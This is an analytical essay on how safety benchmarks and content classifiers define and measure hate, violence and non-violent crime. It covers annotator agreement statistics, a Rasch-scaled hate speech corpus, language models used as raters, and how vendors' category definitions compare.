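Any two definitions of hate differed on between 1 and 8 of the 392 conversations, compared with between 82 and 230 for non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda think this is because non-violent crime is a broader category. Most definitions of hate can be summed up in one sentence, as attacks on people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Non-violent crime can cover drug manufacturing, hacking and copyright infringement, and a paragraph is too short to settle which of these belong. Cisco's one-paragraph definition often gave different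 results from the constitution it was drawn from on crime and harassment, but hardly ever on hate. On this evidence, a short definition may be enough for a category with one clear defining feature.

The low figures for hate, however, could simply reflect how little hate the data contains. HarmBench has no hate category, so probably few of its conversations contain any. Suppose that two definitions each led the model to flag four conversations, with none in common. The two sets of labels would have no overlap in what they count as hate, yet they would differ on only 8 of the 392 conversations, or 20 per 1,000, which is the top of the reported range. The human figure has the same weakness, since 23 per 1,000 is only nine conversations. A fair test would need a dataset with many clear and borderline examples of hate.

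The high figures for crime may also depend on the contents of HarmBench. One request is for a way to download a copyrighted film for free, and Berlin and Swanda found about 100 similar cases. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag the request. Three people disagreed on 118 conversations in this category, so piracy alone may account for most of the disagreement. Disagreement about non-violent crime could have been much lower if the set had contained fewer requests for pirated material.

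Piracy also shows the limits of a long definition, because most annotators didn't apply the relevant rule even though it was in the document. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep so many rules in mind and rely on intuition instead. In other cases the problem was in the document. The hate constitution did not address genocide denial, so it didn't settle how to label a request to argue that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. An early harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures and missed 26 conversations, most of which asked for defamatory falsehoods about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After several revisions the document still missed 48% of the conversations that people considered harassment, down from 65%.

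Berlin and Swanda obtained more encouraging results from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category, they sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's system had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, then weighted the results to match normal traffic. This time they gave different models the same definition and compared their labels. For harassment, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 47.2 of every 1,000 conversations about whether harmful content was present when they used the paragraph, and on 1.5 when they used the constitution. The disagreement rate fell from 12.1 to 1.9 per 1,000 for hate and from 8.1 to 1.5 for non-violent crime.

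Hate did slightly worse than non-violent crime in this comparison, although the margins of error overlap and other pairs of models gave the opposite order. The very large gap seen in HarmBench had disappeared. The two experiments measure different things, since one compares definitions and the other compares models, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the HarmBench figures as fixed properties of the categories.

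The remaining disagreements also look smaller than they are because harassment is rare. Berlin and Swanda put its rate in normal traffic at 0.88%, or about 9 conversations per 1,000, so a disagreement rate of 1.5 per 1,000 amounts to about one disputed conversation for every six that contain harassment. The benefit of a long definition also depends on the model applying it. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, still disagreed with Opus on 6.8 conversations per 1,000. In 93% of its disagreements across the three categories, Nano flagged a conversation that Opus passed, often because it matched a harmful keyword without applying the exclusions.

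This is good evidence that detailed definitions can help capable models label text more consistently, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, because models can label text consistently using a definition that draws the boundary in the wrong place. Berlin and Swanda did not test which parts of the constitutions made the difference, so worked examples or explicit exclusions may matter more than length. They kept the constitutions private because these describe harmful behaviour in detail, so outsiders cannot check a result that favours Cisco's approach. They did not test violence or self-harm, so their results do not show how hate compares with either.

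### Annotator agreement

Most uses of a measure require annotators to agree reasonably well, but annotators can agree even when the definitions are very thin. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) presents 24,051 Arabic prompts in seven harm categories and defines each category in one line. "Harming others", for example, covers queries that contain violence or have "a harming nature". Annotators still reached a kappa of 0.84 for hate speech, 0.82 for self-harm and 0.77 for harming others.

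Part of the reason is that the annotators wrote the prompts themselves to fit a given category, and a teammate with the same training then reviewed them. Recognising hate speech that a colleague wrote as an example is much easier than sorting whatever real users type. Some published labels also fit the definitions badly. The guidelines define harassment as intimidation, targeted abuse or doxxing (publishing someone's private details), yet one example labelled as unsafe harassment is a request for cheap places with lots of women. A high kappa in these conditions is weak evidence of how well the category would work on real conversations.

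Low agreement can also be misleading. Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024), in *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, had ten trained students label videos for six kinds of harm, and measured agreement on about 2,200 of them. Agreement was lowest for hate and harassment, at 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for physical harm and 87.4% for addictive content, such as gambling. After the students had more training, agreement rose to 85.2% for hate and harassment and 89.7% for physical harm. The increase of 26 percentage points for hate and harassment suggests that the first figure reflected the students' preparation as much as the category.

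Kim and colleagues found disagreement between raters that training might not remove. Four people with experience of disability judged chatbot responses, with two judging each response, and their kappa averaged only 0.31. It was 0.09 for responses that pity or glorify disabled people and 0.18 for those that ignore disability where it matters. Physical harm and stereotyping were among the categories with the highest agreement. When the four rated prompts for harmfulness on a five-point scale, they ranked the categories in almost the same order, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. They gave their highest ratings to categories close to their own disabilities. Stricter rules could make such raters agree, but the people writing the rules would have to choose between views the raters hold for good reasons.

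These and other studies give the following picture for the three categories.

| Study | Material | Statistic | Hate | Violence or physical harm | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues, before retraining | YouTube videos | Raw agreement | 58.8%, including harassment | 71.8%, including self-injury | Not separate |
| Jo and colleagues, after retraining | YouTube videos | Raw agreement | 85.2%, including harassment | 89.7%, including self-injury | Not separate |
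| Tonneau and colleagues | Tweets | Kappa | 0.50, for hateful, offensive or neutral | 0.65, for violent or non-violent hate | Not tested |
| Zaghouani and colleagues | Prompts written by annotators | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Kim and colleagues | Chatbot responses about disability | Kappa | Stereotyping among the highest | Physical harm among the highest | Not tested |

Hate ranks below physical harm on YouTube and above harming others in the Arabic prompts. Neither result settles the question, partly because categories with similar names cover different things. Physical harm on YouTube includes suicide, eating disorders, dangerous pranks and footage of fights. In DisaBench, it means unsafe advice to someone who has mentioned a disability, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan, and the category has only ten prompts. Both categories differ from violence in a chatbot benchmark.

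The statistics also respond to how common a category is. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in an audit of Twitter's moderation, with three people labelling each tweet. On the roughly half of the tweets that they also checked for scams and adult content, kappa averaged 0.71 across eight languages for adult content but only 0.25 for scams. Yet annotators gave the same label more than 97% of the time for both. Scams were rare, so chance could account for most of this agreement. If annotators marked 2% of tweets as scams, for example, they would agree on about 96.1% by chance. Observed agreement of 97% would then give

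κ = (0.970 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.23

Tonneau and colleagues say that scams were also harder to label consistently than adult content, so rarity is only part of the explanation. But kappa alone can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of labeling difficulty.

A very common label has the same effect. The students in the YouTube study agreed 88% of the time on whether a video was harmful, but their kappa was only 0.37 because about four in five videos were harmful. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.72 for the same labels. Someone could call this agreement poor, fair or high depending on which number they chose. The problem also affects checks on automated judges. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health counselling by chatbots, a language model and a human annotator agreed on 86.8% of dialogues, with a kappa of 0.33.

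Agreement figures are also hard to compare because the labelling tasks differ. The 0.50 for tweets comes from a choice between hateful, offensive and neutral, so it reflects disputes over whether a tweet was offensive at all, as well as disputes over hate. The 0.65 for violent hate comes from a task in which two people looked only at tweets already labelled hateful. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 when confirming or rejecting a category that someone else had proposed. Choosing freely from a list would have given them more ways to disagree. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, reports 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.66 for offensive or hate speech, but these figures measure agreement between people and an AI judge rather than among people.

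The choice of items and annotators also affects agreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts that its researchers chose because a strong classifier had misclassified them. They expected people to find these prompts hard too. Tonneau and colleagues used one codebook throughout, but kappa was 0.42 for tweets in English and 0.64 for tweets from the United States, which a different group of annotators labelled. That difference, under a single definition, is larger than the gap between hate and harming others in the Arabic study.

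In a fair comparison, the same annotators would label a similar mix of clear and borderline items for each of hate, violence and self-harm, using similarly detailed definitions, and the study would report raw agreement and the share of positive labels alongside kappa. None of these studies does this, so their figures are not good evidence that annotators agree more about hate than about violence or self-harm.

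### Numbers of datasets

A large amount of data may be no safer a sign of maturity than agreement, even if many researchers produced it, because it can contain a lot of repetition, as with the templated hate prompts in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark. Separate datasets can also add little if they repeat each other's definitions, and they may be impossible to combine if their definitions differ.

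The Twitter audit is a better test of whether a large supply of data is enough. English generally has more resources for detecting hate speech than other languages, yet Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers did worse in English than in several other European languages. No classifier could catch most hateful tweets in any language without also flagging many that were not hateful, although such systems tend to score well on curated benchmarks. Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that attacked no protected group, so the classifiers had evidently not learned from existing datasets to reliably distinguish offensive tweets from hateful ones.

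Repeated use can also spread a weak definition. HarmBench sorts its prompts into seven named categories, but Berlin and Swanda found no written criteria for separating them. Prompts that other taxonomies would put under non-violent crime appear under illegal activity, cybercrime, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. Promptfoo and Garak, two popular open-source tools for testing AI systems, both include HarmBench material. Developers who use these tools inherit its categories, and each new set of results makes the categories look more established even though their boundaries are still unclear.

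## Hate speech definitions, scales and continuing disagreements

*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher et al., 2025) describes a tentative consensus that hate speech attacks people because of their group membership or identity. Researchers disagree about which groups count. Some include only a fixed set of protected groups, while others include any group. Researchers also disagree about whether to judge the speaker's intention, the content of the text or its effect on the victim.

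### Five choices behind a definition

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) draws on law and social science to list five choices that anyone defining hate speech has to make, rather than proposing its own definition to end the dispute. It suggests making these choices according to the definition's purpose. A system that supports law enforcement should flag only speech that may be punishable, whereas a social media platform may want to flag much more.

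| Criterion | What the author decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which groups count | Belgian law treats language as the basis of a protected group, but Dutch law does not |
| Dominance | Whether socially dominant groups can be targets | A definition might cover calls for violence against a dominant group but not insults |
| Perpetrator | Whether the speaker's identity or role matters | A chief executive who disparages female engineers can do more harm than an ordinary user |
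| Reference | What links the abuse to the group | "They should lock you up!" is only a threat, but it becomes hate speech if the speaker adds an ethnic slur |
| Effect | What the words could lead to | Most definitions include incitement to violence or hatred, and some add discrimination or insult |

Khurana and colleagues treat only the reference to a group as essential. The text must contain a stereotype, a slur or some mention of a group characteristic, because otherwise nothing separates hate speech from ordinary abuse. For the effect, it is enough that the text could plausibly incite hatred or violence, without proof that it did.

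Authors can also leave part of a definition open on purpose. Researchers who want to learn which groups people see as victims, for example, should let annotators decide for themselves. Leaving a choice open by accident is a problem because each annotator then makes it differently. Khurana and colleagues checked the definitions behind 20 English datasets. Eighteen specified the target groups, but only six specified the kind of reference to them, only five made clear how they treated dominant groups, and none mentioned the perpetrator.

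### Three difficult cases

Suppose a gay man posts a cheerful message calling himself and his friends an anti-gay slur. The message refers explicitly to a protected target, so whether it counts as hate speech depends on the perpetrator. Khurana and colleagues would exempt a speaker who reclaims a slur to reject the insult, but not one who uses it to justify contempt for the group. An annotator who sees only the text often can't tell which the speaker is doing. Other definitions leave less room for this distinction. Nvidia's Aegis taxonomy, as quoted by Egal and Taskin, covers any content that "contains slurs based on sensitive personal characteristics", so a literal reader would flag the message whoever wrote it.

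Counterspeech, which is speech that answers hate, raises a different problem when it quotes the hate. The sentence "My uncle says immigrants are vermin, and he should be ashamed" names a group and repeats a dehumanizing comparison, so it meets the criteria for target and reference. It fails the criterion for effect because the sentence as a whole condemns hatred. The five criteria contain no separate rule about quotation, so annotators would need one in their guidelines.

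Most definitions would not count "Landlords are vermin" as hate speech, because few lists of protected groups include landlords. But Bäumler and colleagues adopt a definition whose list of characteristics ends with "or other" because, they argue, targets differ between cultures and new ones emerge over time. Under that wording, someone could argue that the sentence is hate speech. Politics is an even harder case, because AILuminate's hate category leaves out responses that demean people for their politics, while the survey behind the best-known hate speech scale lists political ideology among the possible grounds for targeting a group. A post that compares a party's voters to vermin could therefore score high on the scale but fall outside AILuminate's category.

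### Building a scale from support to genocide

These cases treat hate speech as either present or absent. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, instead measure how hateful a comment is. They began work on their dataset, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, with a systematized concept, an explicit account of what they wanted to measure. They drew on academic work, American legal doctrine on hate crimes and the policies of large internet companies to describe eight levels.

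| Level | Name | What a comment at this level does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Genocide | Supports or threatens the systematic killing of all or much of a protected group |
| 4 | Violence | Threatens or supports physical force or emotional abuse meant to hurt or kill members of the group |
| 3 | Dehumanization | Denies the group human qualities, for example by comparing it to an insect or a disease |
| 2 | Hostility | Attacks the group with slurs, profanity or insults |
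| 1 | Bias | Shows prejudice against the group |
| 0 | Neutral | Mentions the group without harm |
| −1 | Counterspeech | Answers hate speech in order to undermine it |
| −2 | Supportive | Expresses respect, pride or solidarity |

Kennedy and colleagues next needed comments at every level, but a random sample of social media would probably contain few calls for genocide. They therefore estimated how likely each comment was to mention an identity group and how hateful it was, then oversampled comments that looked supportive, hateful or violently hateful. The final set had 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

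Raters answered ten questions, or items, about each comment rather than placing it directly on the eight levels. Two items cover the comment's general sentiment and how respectful it is towards the group. Others ask whether it insults, humiliates or dehumanizes the group, whether it presents the group as inferior or superior, and whether it attacks or defends the group. Two more ask whether it calls for violence against the group or for the deliberate killing of a large number of its members. Each of these nine items has five ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The last item gives a definition of hate speech and asks whether the comment fits it. Raters can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear".

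The researchers recruited 11,143 raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in August and September 2019. They paid each rater $7 to rate 20 new comments and six from a shared reference set. The shared comments and the overlap between batches let the researchers compare raters who had otherwise read different comments.

### Separating the comment from the rater

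Some people call a comment humiliating when others find it merely rude. Averaging their answers would mix up the hatefulness of the comment with the habits of whoever happened to read it. Kennedy and colleagues separated the two with a Rasch model, a statistical method that psychologists and educators use to place test questions and the people who answer them on one scale. It predicts which of two neighbouring answers a rater will choose:

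log(p_k ÷ p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that the rater chooses answer k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the answer one step less hateful. The four terms on the right are:

- **θ**, the hate score of the comment. This is the quantity that the researchers want to know.
- **δ**, the difficulty of the item. Few comments call for genocide, so the genocide item should have a higher δ than the insult item.
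- **α**, the rater's reluctance to choose the more hateful answer. Rasch researchers call this the rater's "severity", which is easy to confuse with the severity of the comment.
- **τ_k**, the threshold for answer k, which is the extra difficulty of moving up to it from the answer below.

Suppose a comment has a hate score of 1.5 and the item has a difficulty of 0.5. The threshold between "neither disagree nor agree" and "agree" is 0. For a rater with α = 0,

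log odds = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 1

The odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of "agree". For a more reluctant rater with α = 1, the log odds are 0, so the odds are even. The two raters may well give different answers without either making a mistake, and both answers are consistent with the same hate score. The reluctant rater would need a comment with a score of 2.5 to reach odds of 2.7 to 1. Without the correction, a comment that happened to get reluctant raters would look less hateful than it was.

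Kennedy and colleagues therefore don't need raters to give identical answers, but each rater must be consistent enough for a single number to describe that person's rating habits well. They removed raters whose answers suggested poor-quality work.

The Rasch model also requires invariance: the instrument must work the same way regardless of who the raters are and which comments they read. When ratings don't fit the model, Rasch researchers look for a problem with the items, the raters or the construct rather than adding terms to the model until it fits. This makes the method stricter than counting votes, since the scale can fail a test in several ways.

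### What a reliability of 94% shows

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the hate scores. In a Rasch analysis, this is the share of the variation in estimated scores that comes from real differences between comments:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance due to error)

A standard formula converts reliability into the number of levels that the scores can reliably tell apart:

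separation = √(0.94 ÷ 0.06) ≈ 3.96

levels = (4 × 3.96 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 5.6

The scores therefore distinguish five or six levels, more than the two a yes-or-no label allows but fewer than the eight in the theory.

The 94% reliability figure also depends on the mix of comments. The researchers deliberately included many comments from both ends of the scale, which increases the variance of true scores. If that variance were half as large and the error stayed the same, reliability would fall to 0.47 ÷ (0.47 + 0.06), or about 89%. Reliability would likely be below 94% on everyday traffic, where most comments are probably close to neutral.

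Kennedy and colleagues point out that reliability does not show that their scores are unbiased. The correction for α adjusts for differences between raters, so it can't account for something they all miss, such as an insult that only British readers would recognise.

The hate scores correlated 0.66 with a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, but only 0.42 with Jigsaw's classifier for identity attacks. This is a little puzzling, because an identity attack is much closer to hate speech than general rudeness is, so we would expect the opposite if the scores had convergent validity. Part of the reason may be that the dataset contains many supportive comments about identity groups, which could confuse a classifier that looks for attacks on them. Kennedy and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the scores, and its predictions correlated 0.84 with them. This is good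 evidence that software can learn the scale, but it can't show that the scale is valid.

### Language models as raters

Language models now do much of the judging in safety tests, so it matters whether an instrument built for human raters also works for models. In *Rating the Raters* (August 2026), Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use the ten items to rate up to 5,990 comments from the corpus. They then built a scale from the models' answers alone and compared it with the human scale.

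The two scales put the comments in much the same order (rank correlation ρ = 0.916). The models' answers would be a good substitute for human ones if someone only wants to know which comments are worse than others.

The answer options worked less well. On a sound item, the thresholds rise with each step, so a comment must be more hateful to receive "strongly agree" than "agree". When thresholds are out of order, at least one answer is not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness, so it does little to help researchers place a comment on the scale. The models' thresholds rose in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. Insult and status each had one step out of order. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds followed no overall order.

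An agreement statistic would not have revealed the disordered thresholds. On the violence item, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 for the models and 0.697 for human raters. Raters may agree almost perfectly about which comments call for violence and which do not, even when the intermediate answers don't help distinguish between comments. The models' alpha was much lower on the genocide item, at 0.547, and this was the only item on which they agreed with each other less than people did. These alphas come from a smaller set of 70 reference comments, so they are not based on exactly the same ratings as the thresholds.

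The fault also appears in human ratings. For the human scale, researchers had already merged the five answers into two for dehumanization, violence and genocide. They did this for genocide after finding that people's thresholds were miscalibrated too. Sachdeva and Boudol used the merged answers to calculate the correlation of 0.916. A likely explanation is that five degrees of agreement suit a question about respect better than one about whether a comment calls for mass killing, which most people would answer yes or no. The instrument therefore makes fine distinctions among rude and insulting comments, but its items on the worst content are close to binary.

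Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models on the human scale. All nine were more likely than the median human rater to choose hateful answers, but to different degrees. The reluctance term α was −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from the same company. The difference of 0.58 means that GPT-OSS had about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers.

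The overall tendency combines opposite patterns on different items. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers would predict, but they tended to be less ready to call a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. About 88% of both people and models called one comment describing violence against disabled people violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models called it genocidal. Another comment told an immigrant, with swearing, to learn the language, and about 65% of people found it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of models. This appears to be Kennedy and colleagues' example of hostility, which is a level below dehumanization, so most human raters seem to have judged the comment more serious than the scale's designers did.

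Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the wording of severe items literally but label almost any negative language near a mention of an identity group as hate speech, perhaps because of their safety training. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, replacing people with models would change what the top of the scale means, even though the order of comments would barely change.

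The models also fell short on invariance. Reversing the order of the questions made most of them less likely to choose hateful answers, although the effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable models. All nine were more likely to choose hateful answers than the human scale predicted when a comment targeted Muslims, and most were less likely to when it targeted gay people. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a significant difference. With thousands of comments, even small differences can be significant, but a judge with these biases could make a chatbot look worse for one group than for another when its responses were equally bad. More capable models may well be less affected, at least by question order.

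### Incompatible datasets

Other hate speech datasets don't share the Measuring Hate Speech corpus's definition. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) broke down the definitions behind six popular datasets, including this corpus, and found that two definitions include dominant groups as targets, two exclude them and two don't specify. "White men are trash" is therefore hate speech under the definition for HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, but not under the definition for the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset.

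Definitions can differ even when the labels look alike. In 2020 Paula Fortuna and colleagues used averages of word representations to compare the content of labelled classes across datasets. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) report in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that, in this comparison, posts labelled "hate speech" in one well-known Twitter dataset were very different from posts labelled "racism" or "sexism" in another, and much closer to the "identity hate" class in a set of Wikipedia comments. Bäumler and colleagues found the problem still present in their survey of 28 earlier and later datasets, which varied widely in their labels, underlying concepts and annotation methods. They warn that classifiers are hard to compare because the same label can have different meanings.

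The nearly identical labels for hate in the Cisco experiment are consistent with this. Definitions that share a core differ mainly in how they treat dominant groups, reclaimed slurs and veiled insults, and the experiment's conversations probably contained few such cases.

Hate speech classifiers trained on one dataset often do badly on another. Yin and Zubiaga review several studies that measured this with the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases caught, and weights each class equally. In two of the studies, scores fell by about 30 points or more out of 100 when classifiers moved to a new dataset. In a study of BERT, then a newer kind of language model, the drop ranged from 2 to 30 points.

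Several causes besides the definitions contribute to these losses. Some of the original scores were too high because one research team had let information from the test set leak into training and another had duplicated examples before dividing the data. Unfamiliar language also contributes. In one analysis, 43% of the tweets that classifiers wrongly passed contained rare or unknown words. Datasets also differ in their topics, their search terms and their share of explicit abuse.

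Results from Khurana and colleagues in 2024 further weaken the case that incompatible definitions cause hate speech classifiers to transfer poorly between datasets. They trained classifiers on each of the six datasets and tested them on the others, and did not find better transfer between datasets with similar definitions. Poor transfer is therefore only weak evidence that incompatible definitions are the cause, although it remains strong evidence that the classifiers are fragile.

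Their main experiment also showed that a classifier may not follow the definition behind its own training data. They used an expanded version of HateCheck, a set of simple test sentences, and expected at least 80% accuracy on anything a definition explicitly covered, but most classifiers fell short. The one they trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus recognised violent content well but missed much of the hate against the groups in its definition, including men. The training data may partly explain the poor results for men, because one comment calling men trash was labelled hateful and two similar comments were not.

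Khurana and colleagues used the corpus with simple hateful and non-hateful labels, so their result does not directly test the Rasch scale. It does show how easily the advantages of a careful instrument can be lost. An ordinary classifier trained on scores reduced to two classes can be as unreliable as one trained on a much cruder dataset.

### From social media comments to chatbot responses

The corpus also has limits for testing chatbots. Its raters all lived in the United States, its comments are largely in English, and the ratings and comments date from 2019 or earlier. Its items cover a comment and the group it targets but not what the user asked for, which a judge in a chatbot test often needs to know. A chatbot might write a racist speech for the villain of a novel, translate an insulting message for its recipient, or list common slurs for a moderator. Each response could get a high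 hate score for its words alone, but whether it is unsafe depends on a policy about fiction, translation and education that the instrument doesn't include.

A single scale from support to genocide may also fit long responses poorly, because a chatbot can defend one group and demean another in the same answer. Even short comments can do this. Kennedy and colleagues' example of counterspeech defends Muslims by citing the number of gun deaths in the "christian USA", which some Christians might not find respectful. One score has to combine the defence and the slight, although a careful rater could reasonably want to record both.

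### Google's definitions

Some deployed products use definitions that are much less developed than those in research. According to Egal and Taskin, Google defines hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane". Under this definition, swearing at a late train is hate speech, but a politely worded argument for expelling an ethnic minority might not be.

Google has since changed that wording in its documentation. As of October 2026, Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, defines hate speech as content that "promotes violence or incites hatred" against people because of certain attributes. In November 2025 Google still used the older definition and classed negative comments about identity as harassment. Both descriptions probably came from an earlier version of *Safety settings*, for a previous family of models, where they appeared under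 the names "Toxic" and "Derogatory". Google seems to have renamed the categories without rewriting the descriptions, so the older definition of hate speech was probably an oversight rather than a considered view.

Google's current definitions of hate speech still differ across its products. *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on Google's cloud service, counts any negative or harmful comment that targets identity or protected attributes as hate speech. *Understand and configure safety settings*, for app developers who use Google's Firebase platform, includes content that attacks or demeans people, promotes hatred or incites violence. It also lists examples of protected attributes, such as religion, disability and veteran status. The sentence "Women make poor engineers" is negative and demeaning, so it fits both definitions. It is much less clear that it incites hatred, which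 the guide to the Gemini models requires.

The levels in these filters are also easy to misread. In the Gemini guide, a rating of "high" means that the content is very likely to be hate speech, and Google warns that the rating does not measure how severe the harm is. A mild but unmistakable insult could get a higher rating than a veiled call for ethnic cleansing. Google's cloud service also returns a separate severity score. Anyone comparing a Google rating with a score from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus would need to know whether the rating measures likelihood or severity.

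These examples make it hard to call hate a mature category without specifying whose definition is meant. One research team has a detailed construct and a graded scale, while a developer who relies on a commercial filter may have only a one-sentence definition that the filter's provider can change at any time.

### Measuring a contested concept

Researchers can measure hate speech despite disagreement over its meaning, as long as they state which understanding they are measuring, as Jacobs and Wallach advise. Khurana and colleagues think a clear definition can confine most disagreement to borderline cases, though they note that even courts, which try to define hate speech as objectively as possible, have trouble applying their definitions consistently.

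A Rasch scale adds testable predictions. The genocide item should be harder to endorse than the insult item, each higher answer option should require a more hateful comment than the one below it, and the items should work the same way whichever group a comment targets. Some of these predictions failed for people, for language models or for both. Researchers learned from the failures which answer options to merge and which judges to distrust. A dataset with only a yes-or-no label for each comment offers far fewer chances to find such problems.

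Researchers who reject the choices behind the corpus can also change them and repeat the work. A team in Britain could recruit its own raters, fit the same model and check whether the items keep their order. A team whose definition of hate speech excludes attacks on dominant groups could remove those comments and see how far the scale shifts. They would then be arguing about specific results, which is better than arguing about whether hate can be measured at all.

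But explicit definitions don't make different measures interchangeable. Bäumler and colleagues want researchers to use definitions that are as consistent as possible, so that others can compare their results. Khurana and colleagues want each definition to fit its task. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict, because every adjustment for a particular purpose makes comparison with other datasets harder. Consistency is especially important for safety benchmarks because people use them to compare chatbots, but there is also reason to give a benchmark its own definition, since chatbot responses raise questions that tweets do not.

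Sachdeva and Boudol outline how developers of automated judges could do this work. Developers would describe the construct, write items that span it, try the items on several judges, and revise any whose thresholds or difficulties come out in the wrong order. Sachdeva and Boudol have demonstrated the method only on social media comments, and they expect other uses to need new or at least adapted constructs and items. AILuminate's hate results come from a judge that sorts each response into violating or non-violating, and a good hate speech scale elsewhere does not make those results more valid.

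## Violence as a category that combines several kinds of content

Most definitions of hate speech share a core idea, an attack on people because of the group they belong to, but definitions of violence have no such shared idea. Some publishers use the category for any text that depicts violence, while others restrict it to text that helps or supports a violent crime. A novelist's description of a massacre counts as violence under the first definition but not the second.

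### What publishers mean by violence

OpenAI's moderation service applies the "violence" label to content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and has a second label for graphic detail. Threats come under "harassment/threatening", and advice on committing a violent offence under "illicit/violent". OpenAI's earlier moderation models had no category for such advice, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*.

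Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* defines violence more broadly. Its definition covers descriptions of weapons and language about physical actions intended to hurt, damage or kill "someone or something", so writing about smashing a printer with a hammer counts as violent. It lists bullying, stalking and extremism as examples.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 have a "Violent Crimes" category for responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse the commission of violent crimes", as quoted by Egal and Taskin. Vidgen and colleagues used the same phrase in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark. They included murder, physical assault, violent domestic abuse, terror and mass violence, and excluded responses that only describe crimes or state facts about them. AILuminate, the later version, still has a violent crimes category.

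Nvidia's taxonomy combines the two approaches. A judge prompt in *Aegis2.0* (2025) covers text that helps people plan or commit violence, encourages violence, or contains unpleasantly vivid violent imagery. It expressly allows information about violence and discussion of violent historical events.

These definitions draw on six different things:

- **Depiction** shows violence or its results, as a novel or a news report does.
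- **A threat** announces that the speaker will hurt someone.
- **Incitement** urges other people to commit violence.
- **Praise** approves of an attack or an attacker, without necessarily urging anyone to copy them.
- **Practical help** makes violence easier to carry out.
- **Crime** concerns the legal status of the act rather than what the text does. Killing an enemy soldier in battle is usually lawful, so a response that helps plan a battle may not help with a violent crime.

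### Five texts

The table applies the published wording to five short texts. Actual classifiers may behave differently, because they learn from labelled examples as well as from definitions.

| Text | OpenAI | Microsoft | Llama Guard and MLCommons v0.5 | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A battle scene in a war novel | Violence, and also graphic violence if the detail is gory | Low severity, or medium if graphic | Outside the category | Violation only if the imagery is unpleasantly vivid |
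| A news report that a man shot a shopkeeper dead | Violence | Safe or low | Outside the category | Permitted |
| "Daniel Price, I'm going to break your legs" | Harassment/threatening; **no clear ruling** under violence | Medium | **No clear ruling** | **No ruling** under violence; Aegis has a separate threat category |
| "The man who attacked the parade is a hero" | **No ruling** | Medium, or high if the attack was terrorism | Violation, if praise counts as endorsement | **No clear ruling** |
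| "How can I hurt my neighbour?" | **No clear ruling** | Medium | **No ruling** on the request; a helpful answer is a violation | **No clear ruling** on the request; a helpful answer is a violation |

No text gets the same treatment in every column. The news report counts as violent content under OpenAI's definition but is clearly acceptable under Aegis. OpenAI advises developers to use its scores as signals for their own policies, and does not treat its label as a verdict that content is harmful. Its documentation includes a single frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. That score suits a filter on a children's website, but evaluators who used it to judge chatbots would penalize one for accurately summarizing the film.

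The request about the neighbour is hard to classify because several definitions describe what a response does. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers content that "gives advice or instruction", which the question doesn't do, but its example, "how to shoplift", reads like a request. Microsoft's wording is clearer because it includes both requests for advice on a violent act and the advice itself.

Microsoft is the only one of these publishers whose violence category classifies all five texts. Like its hate category, it has four levels with written descriptions and examples, so violence isn't always defined in just a sentence or two. But the order of the levels is a problem, because a reference to a known mass shooting gets the same medium rating as instructions for hurting someone, even if the writer doesn't endorse the attack. Microsoft also lists media and history among the safe contexts, so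 an ordinary news report about a massacre could be either safe or medium.

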